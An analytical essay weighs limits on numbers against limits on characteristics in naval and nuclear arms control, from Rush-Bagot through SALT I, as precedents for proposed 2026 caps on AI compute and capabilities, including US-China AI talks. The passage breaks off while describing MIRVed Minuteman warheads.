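# Limits on Numbers and Limits on Characteristics in Arms Control, as Precedents for Capping AI Research

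## Two kinds of limit, and the AI proposals that resemble them

Arms control is cooperation between states that might one day fight each other, usually by treaty, to make war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. Such treaties restrict weapons in two main ways. A quantitative limit caps the number of units a party may have, such as missile launchers, or their total size, such as the tonnage of its battleships. A qualitative limit restricts what each unit may be or do, such as the calibre of its guns, its range or its explosive force. Proposals to slow down AI research divide in a similar way. Some would cap the computing power that developers use, and others would cap what the resulting models can do. States have two centuries of experience with both kinds of limit on weapons but have agreed on neither kind for AI. Anyone choosing between the AI proposals therefore has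 reason to ask which weapons limits the parties could check, which ones lasted, and whether the answer applies to AI.

The Rush-Bagot Agreement of 29 April 1817 between Britain and the United States is one of the oldest examples of arms control, and it used both kinds of limit. Burns's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, an encyclopedia history of the subject, describes the Great Lakes at the end of the War of 1812. The British flagship there was a three-decker more powerful than Nelson's *Victory*, two larger British ships were under construction, and the Americans had started on two that would have been the biggest warships in the world. The agreement instead set a quantitative limit for each country of one armed vessel on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. It also set qualitative limits, under which no vessel could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one eighteen-pound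 cannon. Together, these terms held each side to four ships, 400 tons and four guns. Either the limit on number or the limit on size would have left a gap by itself, since each side could have built four very large ships under the first or many small gunboats under the second.

Two common qualitative limits are the type ban, which forbids a whole class of weapon, and the performance threshold, which sets the line at a measured level of performance, such as explosive yield or, for an AI model, a test score. Burns lists the outlawing of weapons separately from limits on them, but grants that the effect is the same. The boundary between the two is not sharp, because a ban on a class of weapon is also a ceiling of zero on the number of weapons in that class. A type ban still belongs with the qualitative limits, because the parties have to agree on which characteristics make a weapon a member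 of the class.

### Checking and cheating

Verification means checking whether the other party is keeping its promise. Cold War negotiators relied on two sources of evidence. National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and sensors, which it uses to check another state's compliance without asking permission. On-site inspection is done at the site by inspectors from the other party or an international agency. Inspectors can see much more, so a state with secrets is slower to let them in.

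The gap between the two is widest with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each with its own target. A closed silo looks the same from orbit whether the missile inside carries ten warheads or one. Treaty drafters get round this with a counting rule, which sets how many units an observed object counts as. If the rule assigns ten warheads to every missile of a given type, then fifty of those missiles count as 500 warheads, however many they actually carry. The treaty total may therefore differ from the real number of warheads, but both sides can check it.

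Parties to an agreement most fear breakout, a rapid move, open or secret, from compliance to a militarily or strategically useful excess. The danger depends on the response window, the time a party has to act between detecting a breakout and being put at a disadvantage by it. A battleship took years to build, so a rival that noticed a new hull early had time to start one of its own. If the window is a few weeks, an annual inspection gives very little protection.

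### What there is to limit in AI

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. People count it in operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations), in chips or in chip-hours. A training run is the process that makes a model: software feeds data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, over and over, until its predictions are good. The compute of a run is the product of four quantities:

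compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds

If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. An arms controller who knows how many chips of what type a developer has, and for how long, can use the same formula to calculate the maximum compute, without knowing what the chips were doing. In this illustration, the maximum is about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, which assumes the chips run at full speed.

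A compute cap limits the compute used per training run, in total, or for one purpose. An allocation cap is a compute cap that limits the share of a developer's compute that may go to one purpose, such as capabilities research (work to make models more capable). A capability cap limits how capable a model may be, or how capable it may be if developers use it for AI research.

A fixed cap on compute limits capability less over time because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that yields the same capability from less compute. Suppose, for simplicity, that better methods halve the necessary compute every year. Three years after signing, parties that fully complied with a cap of 10^26 operations could reach a capability that would have required 8 × 10^26 operations when they signed.

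Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. If it speeds up the discovery of better methods, any fixed compute cap will become less restrictive sooner, and this could happen without any new chips for an inspector to count. Much of the interest in capability caps comes from this worry.

### Why the question is live

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories argued that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, that capabilities may then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international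 effort to develop technical and governance tools for steering the pace of automated AI development, which they said do not exist yet, but they did not call for a pause. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta.

The signatories agreed on little. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become too broad. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan in a crisis than panic. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want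 there to be a way to slow AI development, but it is no evidence of what exactly should be restricted.

Two proposals for limits on AI appeared within a week of each other in November. One would cap the compute that developers use for capabilities research. The other came from Pachocki, who called on 22 November for common limits based in part on how well a model predicts text, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* reported.

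### Where the United States and China stand

Both November proposals are addressed to companies. Governments have not negotiated any quantitative or qualitative limit on AI with each other, and the United States and China have so far agreed only to talk.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade consultations. China's commerce ministry confirmed this in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a further exchange and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November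 2026". The American text also uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses AI.

It is not clear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific summit there, and discussed AI. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting contains this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific restrictions on military systems. The formal dialogue was a separate event, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), gave its date as 27 November. There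 appears to be no report up to the end of that month that it took place.

Even a successful session would not have been arms control. Analysts writing in War on the Rocks call the September agreement a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step to make rivals less opaque to each other, like the Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963. It has no verification or enforcement. They think the great powers have little interest in anything stronger, and note that New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. They also argue that AI itself would be hard to limit because it is a general-purpose technology, cheating is hard to detect, and neither government yet knows how much military advantage it would be giving up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely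 for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The talks may still matter for later limits. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, which is some of the groundwork for a capability cap. Even a hotline raises a problem of definition. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A hotline would be a low-stakes way to practise deciding what counts, which is also the hard part of many qualitative limits.

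The arrangement is insecure, though, because the AI dialogue is held under the trade consultations, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Xi and Trump expect to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Three questions to ask of any limit

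The distinction between quantitative and qualitative limits, which at first seems to separate the two November proposals, is too coarse to be much use for AI or for weapons. It combines three differences that matter to a negotiator for separate reasons: whether the limit applies to each unit or to the total, whether it restricts an input or a performance, and whether an outsider can see if a party complies.

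A party limited only in the size of each unit can still raise its total by building more units, and a party limited only in its total can put all of it into one enormous unit. A limit on unit size also encourages parties to build just below it. The naval treaty of 1922 capped battleships but not the number of smaller warships, and Burns describes admirals rushing to build cruisers just below the 10,000 tons at which a ship became a capital ship. A developer under a cap per training run could similarly do many runs slightly below the cap, or claim that two runs are separate when the second starts from where the first stopped.

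An input limit restricts what goes into a thing, such as steel, warheads or computing operations. A performance limit is more direct, because it restricts what comes out in use, such as yield, range or a score. An input limit works only as long as the input is a fair guide to the output, and algorithmic progress keeps making compute a less reliable guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The commenter was unsure that text prediction is the right quantity to pace, but thought it much better than compute alone, because a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A performance limit avoids this problem, but somebody has to run the test, and the party under test may prefer a low score.

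Limits on characteristics can be easier to verify than limits on numbers. Anyone with a view of the harbour can estimate the length of a ship's hull, which is a characteristic, whereas the number of shells in a stockpile is hard to check if they are stored in a cellar, out of sight of satellites.

Some cases that the two-way division handles badly, with two easier ones for comparison:

| Limit | Each unit or total | Input or performance | Visible from outside |
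|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000-ton maximum per battleship (Washington Naval Treaty, 1922) | Each ship | Input | Partly: the hull shows, its exact weight does not |
| No more than one warhead per land-based missile (START II, 1993, never in force) | Each missile | Input | Partly: flight tests show, loaded warheads do not |
| 150-kiloton maximum for underground nuclear tests (Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974) | Each test | Performance | Yes, by seismometer, with a margin of error |
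| Ceiling on missile launchers (SALT I, 1972) | Total | Input | Yes, mostly by satellite |
| FLOP cap per training run | Each run | Input | Poorly: the data centre shows, the run does not |
| Cap on compute for capabilities research | Total for one purpose | Input | Poorly: the purpose of a computation does not show |
| Cap on how well a model predicts text | Each model | Performance | No: a tester needs the model |

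A cap on the FLOP used in each training run is a qualitative limit, but of the AI proposals it is the most likely to mislead, because it is expressed as a large number and so looks like a ceiling on launchers. Its closest relative among weapons limits is a maximum ship size. It limits each run but not the number of runs, just as the 35,000-ton limit applied to each battleship and did not by itself restrict how many battleships a navy could have. The AI counterpart of a launcher ceiling would be a cap on a developer's or a country's total compute, or on its stock of chips, so the success of launcher ceilings is the wrong precedent to cite for a per-run cap.

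The 150-kiloton limit is also a numerical limit on each unit, in this case each test. A state could keep larger warheads as long as it never tested one above that limit.

None of the AI limits does well in the last column. They might still be verifiable, since inspectors inside a data centre could learn things that satellites cannot detect. But an AI limit of either kind would probably depend on such access from the start, whereas the launcher ceilings of the 1970s could be verified by national technical means.

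### Three tests of a limit

Three tests are enough to judge how a limit turned out: whether compliance could be checked, whether the limit lasted, and whether it restrained what mattered.

The test of checking is whether the means the parties had at the time would have given warning inside the response window. Methods perfected later do not count in a treaty's favour.

How long a limit lasted is, alone, weak evidence about whether to copy it, because a well-designed limit can collapse over a quarrel that has little to do with its design. The naval limits of the interwar years ended on 31 December 1936, after Japan had demanded parity and Britain and the United States had refused it. Burns attributes the collapse to politics, since the whole system depended on Japan being content with its place in the world, and by 1934 the men who dominated Japanese policy were not.

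The hardest test of a limit is whether it restrained what mattered. Doty (1991), in *Arms Control*, distinguishes two paths that arms controllers had taken over the preceding thirty years. One aimed at stability, so that neither side would find a first strike worth the risk, and his model for it is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The other negotiated numerical limits, on the assumption that fewer weapons would mean less temptation to use them, less destruction and lower cost. Doty reports the objection that mindless reductions could be destabilising, and he accepts that it is sometimes right. Both sides can comply fully with a ceiling on launchers and still find a first strike as tempting as before. For AI, the July signatories hold that what matters is the gap between what systems can do and how well people can understand and control them. A compute cap that every developer obeyed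 would still fail if capabilities kept rising through better methods.

A limit can also do badly on one of these tests and well on the others. Rush-Bagot's naval terms were violated, fortification of the border region continued, and during the Civil War the US Senate voted to terminate the agreement. Burns still calls it the most enduring American arms control undertaking and one of the most successful, because it made both countries safer and saved them a great deal of money.

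## Limits on ship size and gun calibre, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 applied Rush-Bagot's two kinds of limit to the main fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The First World War had left these powers in a naval race, and Burns counts more than 200 warships under construction before the end of 1921. That year the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the other four powers to Washington. He overruled his admirals and opened the conference with a detailed plan to halt all construction of capital ships (the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet).

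The plan succeeded partly because of money. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study of interwar arms agreements, reports that the First World War had drained Britain and that Japan did not appear to have the resources to compete. The United States could have afforded to outbuild both, but neither its leaders nor its citizens wanted to.

### Totals and maximum sizes

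The treaty capped the total tonnage of each party's capital ships, which is a quantitative limit. It also set two qualitative limits. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and none could carry a gun of more than 16 inches in calibre, the diameter of the bore. The full text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

| Party | Capital-ship total (tons) | Ships of 35,000 tons that would fill it | Aircraft-carrier total (tons) |
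|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

The totals applied to the fleets the parties would have after replacing their old ships. Until then, each party could keep the ships the treaty listed by name. Britain's listed ships came to 580,450 tons, above its ceiling. They included the battlecruiser *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, because the 35,000-ton limit covered only ships built or acquired later.

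A total in tons leaves each navy free to choose between a few large ships and more small ones. Italy insisted on this freedom in a note to its replacement table, which ibiblio reproduces. It could lawfully have built seven ships of 25,000 tons instead of five of 35,000. In practice, the three largest navies came down to the numbers in the third column. A second treaty, which the five powers signed in London in 1930, required the United States to give up three more capital ships, Britain five and Japan one, leaving them with 15, 15 and 9 respectively.

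The Washington Treaty also set the timing of replacement and disposal. A party could replace a capital ship only when it was twenty years old and, with a few exceptions, could not lay the keel of a new one until November 1931. The London Treaty extended this building holiday to the end of 1936, with an exception for France and Italy. For ships due for immediate disposal, the owner had six months to remove the guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, and eighteen months to sink the ship or break it up.

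Aircraft carriers had their own limit on total tonnage and a normal maximum of 27,000 tons each. They also had a gun limit because, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a navy could otherwise have put a flight deck on a battleship and called it a carrier.

### What counts as a ton

A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and everything aboard, so it changes with the load. The Italian cruiser *Gorizia* displaced 11,683 tons with a lighter load and 14,301 tons fully loaded, according to Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*. A 10,000-ton limit is therefore ambiguous unless the parties agree on the load at which displacement is measured.

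The conference settled on standard displacement, which is the weight of the ship complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with all its ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). According to Naval Gazing, the Americans had objected to the obvious alternative, which was to weigh every ship with a fixed fraction of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. Standard displacement suited a navy with long distances to cover, because fuel for a Pacific crossing did not count against the limit. The treaty also defined the ton as 2,240 pounds.

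### Cruisers had a maximum size but no total

Smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a party could build any number of them. A cruiser at both limits was therefore the most powerful surface warship, carriers aside, that a party could add without using any of its quota. This explains the rush of cruiser building that Burns describes.

By 1930 the United States planned to complete fifteen 8-inch cruisers by 1935, totalling 150,000 tons, an average of exactly 10,000 tons each. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a Heritage Foundation paper against a nuclear test ban, Spring (1999) argues that the other powers kept building cruisers, destroyers and submarines until the United States had lost its parity with Britain and its superiority over Japan. He blames a lack of enforcement, but the fault lay in the treaty's terms, which permitted any number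 of these ships, so building more of them was not a violation.

The obvious remedy was to set a total for cruisers too, but the two largest navies wanted different ships. According to the Naval Submarine League, the United States wanted large ships with large guns, while Britain wanted more, smaller vessels. States with differently built forces struggle to agree on which cuts are equal. In *The Crisis in Arms Control*, Jacobson (1984) calls this kind of problem comparability and regards it as the main technical obstacle to arms control between the wars.

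The London Treaty (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) avoided the problem by dividing cruisers into two classes at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches and limiting the total tonnage of each class. Only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted this part of the treaty.

| Party | Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | Their total (tons) | Average per ship (tons) | Total for cruisers with smaller guns (tons) |
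|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 10,000 | 143,500 |
| British Commonwealth | 15 | 146,800 | 9,787 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 9,033 | 100,450 |

The United States could also swap each of its last three large-gun cruisers for 15,166 tons of small-gun ones, roughly three tons for every two given up. The negotiators appear to have worked this figure out backwards from equal totals, rather than from an exchange rate between gun sizes. If the United States had swapped all three, its cruisers of both kinds would have totalled 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's 339,000.

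Each new limit on total tonnage required further definitions to prevent evasion. The London Treaty capped destroyers at 1,850 tons each and set a total tonnage for each navy, of which only 16% could be in ships above 1,500 tons. It exempted small warships altogether, but those between 600 and 2,000 tons had to have no torpedoes, no more than four guns above 3 inches and a design speed of no more than 20 knots. Without such conditions, navies could have switched to building exempt ships, as they had switched from battleships to cruisers after 1922.

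France and Italy remained free to build cruisers, so the other three agreed that any of them that felt threatened by an outsider's construction could raise its own tonnage after telling the other two why. The other two could then make proportionate increases.

### The *Mogami* class

Japan's *Mogami* cruisers met the new calibre limit but had hulls that could take larger guns. According to Navypedia, Japan had room for 50,955 tons of new cruisers under the London Treaty before the end of 1936. Its naval staff planned four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, using all but 55 tons. The designers began with plans for an improved heavy cruiser and gave the first four ships fifteen 155-millimetre (6.1-inch) guns each, in five triple turrets. This was the largest calibre allowed in the smaller-gun class, and NavWeaps dates the gun's design to 1930, the year of the treaty.

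So much armament did not fit into the declared 8,500 tons. Military Wiki gives the true design weight as 9,500 tons and the weight on trials as 11,169. The trials figure may include fuel, so it is a poor guide to standard displacement, but Japan, a party to the treaty, had falsely declared a weight 1,000 tons below the design weight. At 9,500 tons, each ship would still have been within the 10,000-ton limit. Together, however, the four ships exceeded their declared weight by about 4,000 tons, which breached the limit on total tonnage because Japan had planned to use nearly all of its allowance. The ships were also top-heavy, their hull welds cracked during gunnery trials, and the bulges that Japan added for stability slowed them by two knots.

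From 1939 Japan replaced the triple turrets on four ships with twin turrets of 8-inch guns, and moved some of the old turrets to the battleship *Yamato*. This broke no treaty, since Japan's obligations had ended on 31 December 1936. Before that date, the same change would have put four more ships into the large-gun class, where Japan's limit was twelve. The calibre limit controlled the ships' guns while it was in force, but it left Japan with four hulls that could take the larger gun soon afterwards.

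### Japan rejects the ratio

The Washington totals allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would withdraw (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). That was the last month in which it could give notice and still leave at the end of 1936, the earliest date the treaty allowed. Notice from any one party ended the treaty for all five.

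When the powers met in London to negotiate a replacement, Japan proposed what it called a common upper limit. Norman Davis, who had led the US delegation, explained the American refusal to a Senate committee in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936). He said the proposal would have changed the ratio from 5-5-3 to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. He accepted that Japan had a right to equal security, but argued that equal fleets would have made Japan superior because the three countries differed in their needs and vulnerability. Japan left the conference after a few weeks.

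Japan and Davis could both call their positions equality, since Japan meant equal fleets and Davis meant equal security. Limits on characteristics avoid this dispute because a maximum of 35,000 tons per ship is the same for every navy, so none has to accept a lower rank in writing.

The dispute over ratios was probably not the only reason Japan left. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study concludes that Japan's leaders left because they thought the limits would hinder their plans for empire, and that they were probably right. It adds that Washington had little to bargain with, because the American fleet was below its treaty limits and public opinion made it hard to threaten to resume the arms race.

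### The treaty of 1936 and its escalator clause

Britain, France and the United States went on without Japan and signed the Second London Naval Treaty on 25 March 1936. It set no limits on the total size of each navy. Davis told the senators that he regretted this, but that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the old limits and ratios.

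NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* gives the qualitative limits in full, and several were stricter than before. The limit on battleships stayed at 35,000 tons, but their maximum gun calibre fell from 16 inches to 14. The limit on carriers fell from 27,000 tons to 23,000. Until 1943 no party could lay down a cruiser above 8,000 tons, a cruiser with guns above 6.1 inches, or a battleship below 17,500 tons. Apart from carriers and auxiliaries, then, nobody could start a new warship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, so nobody could restart the contest of the 1920s by building a slightly larger cruiser.

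Each party also had to announce its building programme every year and, at least four months before laying a keel, send the others the ship's displacement, dimensions, horsepower, speed and guns. Among smaller navies, Greece and Turkey in 1930, and Turkey and the Soviet Union in 1931, had already promised each other six months' notice of any new warship, because their fleets were too different for a ratio to make sense.

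Japan and Italy had not signed, so the treaty allowed its limits to be loosened. The 14-inch gun limit would go back up to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not agreed to it by the time the treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest.

The more general provision became known as the escalator clause. It applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a battleship, carrier or submarine beyond the limits. A party that wanted to respond had to notify the others, stating exactly how far it meant to depart from the limits and why. The parties would then consult to keep the departure as small as possible. Three months after the first notification, every party was free to depart from the limits for the rest of the treaty's term, unless they had agreed otherwise. A similar clause covered cruisers.

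The Navy General Board describes the clause as a hedge by the democracies against cheating that they suspected but could not prove. A public accusation would have had diplomatic consequences well beyond naval affairs. The clause let them respond to the ships of a country outside the treaty without first proving that anyone had broken a promise.

The limits did not last long. Japan never agreed to the 14-inch maximum for guns, so the maximum reverted to 16 inches by 1 April 1937. In early 1938 the three signatories asked Japan whether it was building beyond the limits, and Japan declined to say. The signatories invoked the escalator clause and, on 30 June 1938, raised the maximum battleship displacement from 35,000 tons to 45,000. Italy joined the treaty that December, and Britain told the Italian ambassador that it did not intend to build beyond 40,000 tons unless another European country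 did, according to the Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938). War broke out nine months later, and the treaty allowed a party at war to suspend its obligations.

The new treaty lost its calibre limit within a year of Davis's testimony and its tonnage limit just over two years after it, although he had suggested that the treaty might outlast the old ones because it was less rigid. The flexibility was still of some use, because the three parties that raised the tonnage limit did so together and kept a common maximum.

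The 14-inch calibre limit put Britain at a lasting disadvantage. The new British *King George V* battleships followed the limit and kept 14-inch guns after it lapsed. No rule restricted how many battleships Britain could build, and in January 1936 the Admiralty had a schedule for ten by 1940-41.

### What the parties could check

The three treaties relied on exchanges of data and did not provide for inspection. The Washington Treaty required each party to report the standard displacement of a new capital ship or carrier, together with its length, beam and draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline), and the London Treaty extended this requirement to cruisers and smaller ships. If the dimensions were accurate, a rival's naval architects could use them to test whether the declared displacement was plausible, but a party that meant to cheat could misreport the dimensions too.

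The *Gorizia* is the clearest breach. Italy commissioned the ship in 1931, while the Washington Treaty was in force, with a standard displacement of 11,683 tons, about 17% above the limit for a cruiser. In August 1936, according to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, a fuel explosion damaged the *Gorizia* off Spain and forced it into Gibraltar for emergency repairs. Dockyard workers and naval staff there could easily tell that the ship was much heavier and better armoured than its published specifications, and reported it. The British Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised the matter with Italy.

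Nobody had established from a distance that the *Gorizia* was illegally heavy, because an observer who did not know how full its tanks were could not have told a heavy ship from one that had just refuelled. The *Gorizia* was about 183 metres long and 20.6 metres wide. If the hull at the waterline filled 70% of that rectangle, a reasonable guess for a slender warship, each extra metre of draught meant about 2,700 metric tons of extra weight. The illegal excess, about 1,700 metric tons, would have made the ship sit some 63 centimetres lower. A full load of fuel and water would have lowered it by nearly a metre.

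Gun calibre was somewhat easier to judge than weight, since the guns were visible on deck. But a difference of an inch or two is hard to see from a distance, and a navy could change the guns later, as Japan did. Numbers were the easiest to check, since battleships were slow to build and the Washington Treaty listed the existing ones by name. The false figures for the *Gorizia* and the *Mogami* class both concerned weight, the hardest of the three to observe.

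Japan broke no treaty by building the *Yamato*, although the ship often appears in accounts of Japanese cheating. Japan laid it down in November 1937, ten months after its obligations had ended, and completed it at more than 60,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. The earlier treaties had not forbidden Japan to design such a ship while they were in force. Japan hid the work, officially describing the guns as 40-centimetre (about 16-inch) weapons, and the Americans did not learn the real calibre until after the war. When it built the ship, Japan no longer owed anyone data, so the secrecy is evidence of what the other navies lost when the treaties ended, not of how well the treaties had worked.

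### Restraint or redirection

Historians and policy writers still disagree about whether the treaties restrained naval competition or only moved it elsewhere. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study warns that the interwar pacts can provide a precedent for "nearly any sophisticated argument", and many of the people who cite them are arguing about a later treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991), which argues for cutting the American and Soviet fleets, presents them as an instructive example of mutual benefit. Spring cites the Washington Treaty as a failure in his case against the test ban.

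The American fleet was smaller than the treaties allowed, so Washington could have built more ships without breaking any limit, and chose not to. This counts against the critics' main charge, as Arms Control Wonk summarises it, that the treaties left the United States unprepared for the Second World War. But the treaties, or the hopes people placed in them, may still have helped delay rearmament. The 1968 study finds that American opinion became so attached to naval reduction that rearmament was politically difficult even when no treaty was possible.

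The historian Stephen Pelz traces the naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor to the end of the treaties and the failure of the 1936 conference, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. Few people worried at the time. American and British leaders were confident of winning any race with Japan, and the *Los Angeles Times* welcomed one. Pelz's account implies that the limits had been holding back a race, although a Japan bent on empire might have started one whatever the conference decided.

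Ship construction in this period supports both sides, for different classes of ship. The Washington Treaty limited both the total tonnage and the maximum size of battleships, and the three largest navies scrapped battleships and laid down almost no new ones for about fifteen years. For cruisers the treaty set only a maximum size, and the same navies competed in building them until the London Treaty added totals. Some of the money saved on battleships probably went into those cruisers, but a 10,000-ton cruiser was much smaller than the 35,000-ton battleships the treaty allowed.

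## Ceilings on launchers and warheads, from SALT I to New START

The Washington Treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a navy could build, so the navies competed in numbers. Fifty years later the United States and the Soviet Union did roughly the reverse with nuclear missiles. In the Interim Agreement of 26 May 1972, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced it, they froze the number of launchers (the land silos and submarine tubes that hold and fire missiles). The agreement put few limits on what each missile could carry, and the two countries went on to compete in warheads.

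### What a satellite could count

The negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could find them. A silo stayed in one place and took months to dig. Missile submarines took years to build and spent time in port, where the hatches over their tubes were visible. Warheads were small and sat out of sight under the nose of the missile, so counting them would have required inspectors, whom the Soviet Union was not ready to admit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that satellites did the checking instead of people on site. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

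The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of* (1972) contains the full text of the agreement. After 1 July 1972, neither country could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the land-based missiles with which each could reach the other, but both could finish launchers already under construction. The agreement set no total for ICBMs, but the American government counted 1,054 launchers of its own and 1,618 Soviet ones under this freeze. A protocol gave exact figures for submarine-launched missiles.

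| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers under the freeze (American count) | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, built or under construction, 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

A party could add submarine launchers above its 1972 figure, up to its ceiling, only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. The United States could have added 54 and the Soviet Union 210.

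The unequal figures raised the same comparability problem as the interwar navies had. SALT I did not cover heavy bombers, of which the United States had many more than the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegation also pointed to the missile submarines of America's NATO allies and claimed a right to build more Soviet ones if the allies added to theirs. The American delegation rejected this claim.

The freeze also left out mobile ICBM launchers. According to a treaty history from the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the Soviet side argued that a freeze should not cover them because neither country had any. The Americans wanted a ban because mobile launchers would be hard to verify. They dropped this demand to get the agreement, and instead declared that they would consider any deployment of mobile launchers inconsistent with its objectives.

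### The silo rule and the SS-19

A freeze on launchers does little if each side can put much more powerful missiles in them, so SALT I included two rules about characteristics. Neither side could convert a launcher for a light ICBM into one for a modern heavy ICBM, and neither could significantly increase its silos' dimensions. The negotiators agreed that "significantly" meant by more than 10 to 15%.

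Both rules were loose. A silo widened by 15% has 32% more volume (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and one also deepened by 15% has 52% more (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). A new missile may also fill more of its silo than the old one did. The two sides also never agreed on what a heavy missile was. The Soviet delegation had refused to accept a common definition, and on the day of signing the American delegation declared that it would treat as heavy any ICBM with a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM then in service.

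The Soviet Union then put a new missile, the SS-19, into rebuilt silos that had held the older and much smaller SS-11. An SS-11 could attack one target, while an SS-19 could carry six warheads, each aimed at a separate target. The American definition classed the SS-19 as heavy, which made the conversion forbidden, but the Soviet Union had never agreed to that definition. It still had exactly the number of launchers the freeze allowed, but each converted silo could now threaten six times as many targets.

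The next treaty, SALT II, supplied the missing definition. It classed an ICBM as heavy if it exceeded the heaviest existing light ICBM in launch-weight or throw-weight, which is the weight of the warheads and of the equipment that releases and protects them. The American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* identifies the SS-19 as the heaviest light missile. The Soviet Union therefore kept the missile that the lack of a definition had allowed, and the SS-19's weights became the upper limits for later light ICBMs. SALT II also replaced the rule on silo dimensions with one that let silo volume increase by at most 32%, the same as a 15% increase in diameter alone.

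Even silos were not always easy to interpret. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists the building of "special-purpose silos" among the alleged Soviet breaches of the 1972 freeze. The Soviets said these were launch control centres. Satellites could detect the excavation but could not show what it was for. START I later barred both sides from converting launch-control silos into missile silos.

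### More warheads on the same launchers

The American Minuteman force shows what MIRVs did to a ceiling on launchers. In early 1970 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in 1,000 silos, with one warhead each. By 1975 it had replaced 550 of them with the Minuteman III, which carried three:

450 × 1 + 550 × 3 = 2,100 warheads

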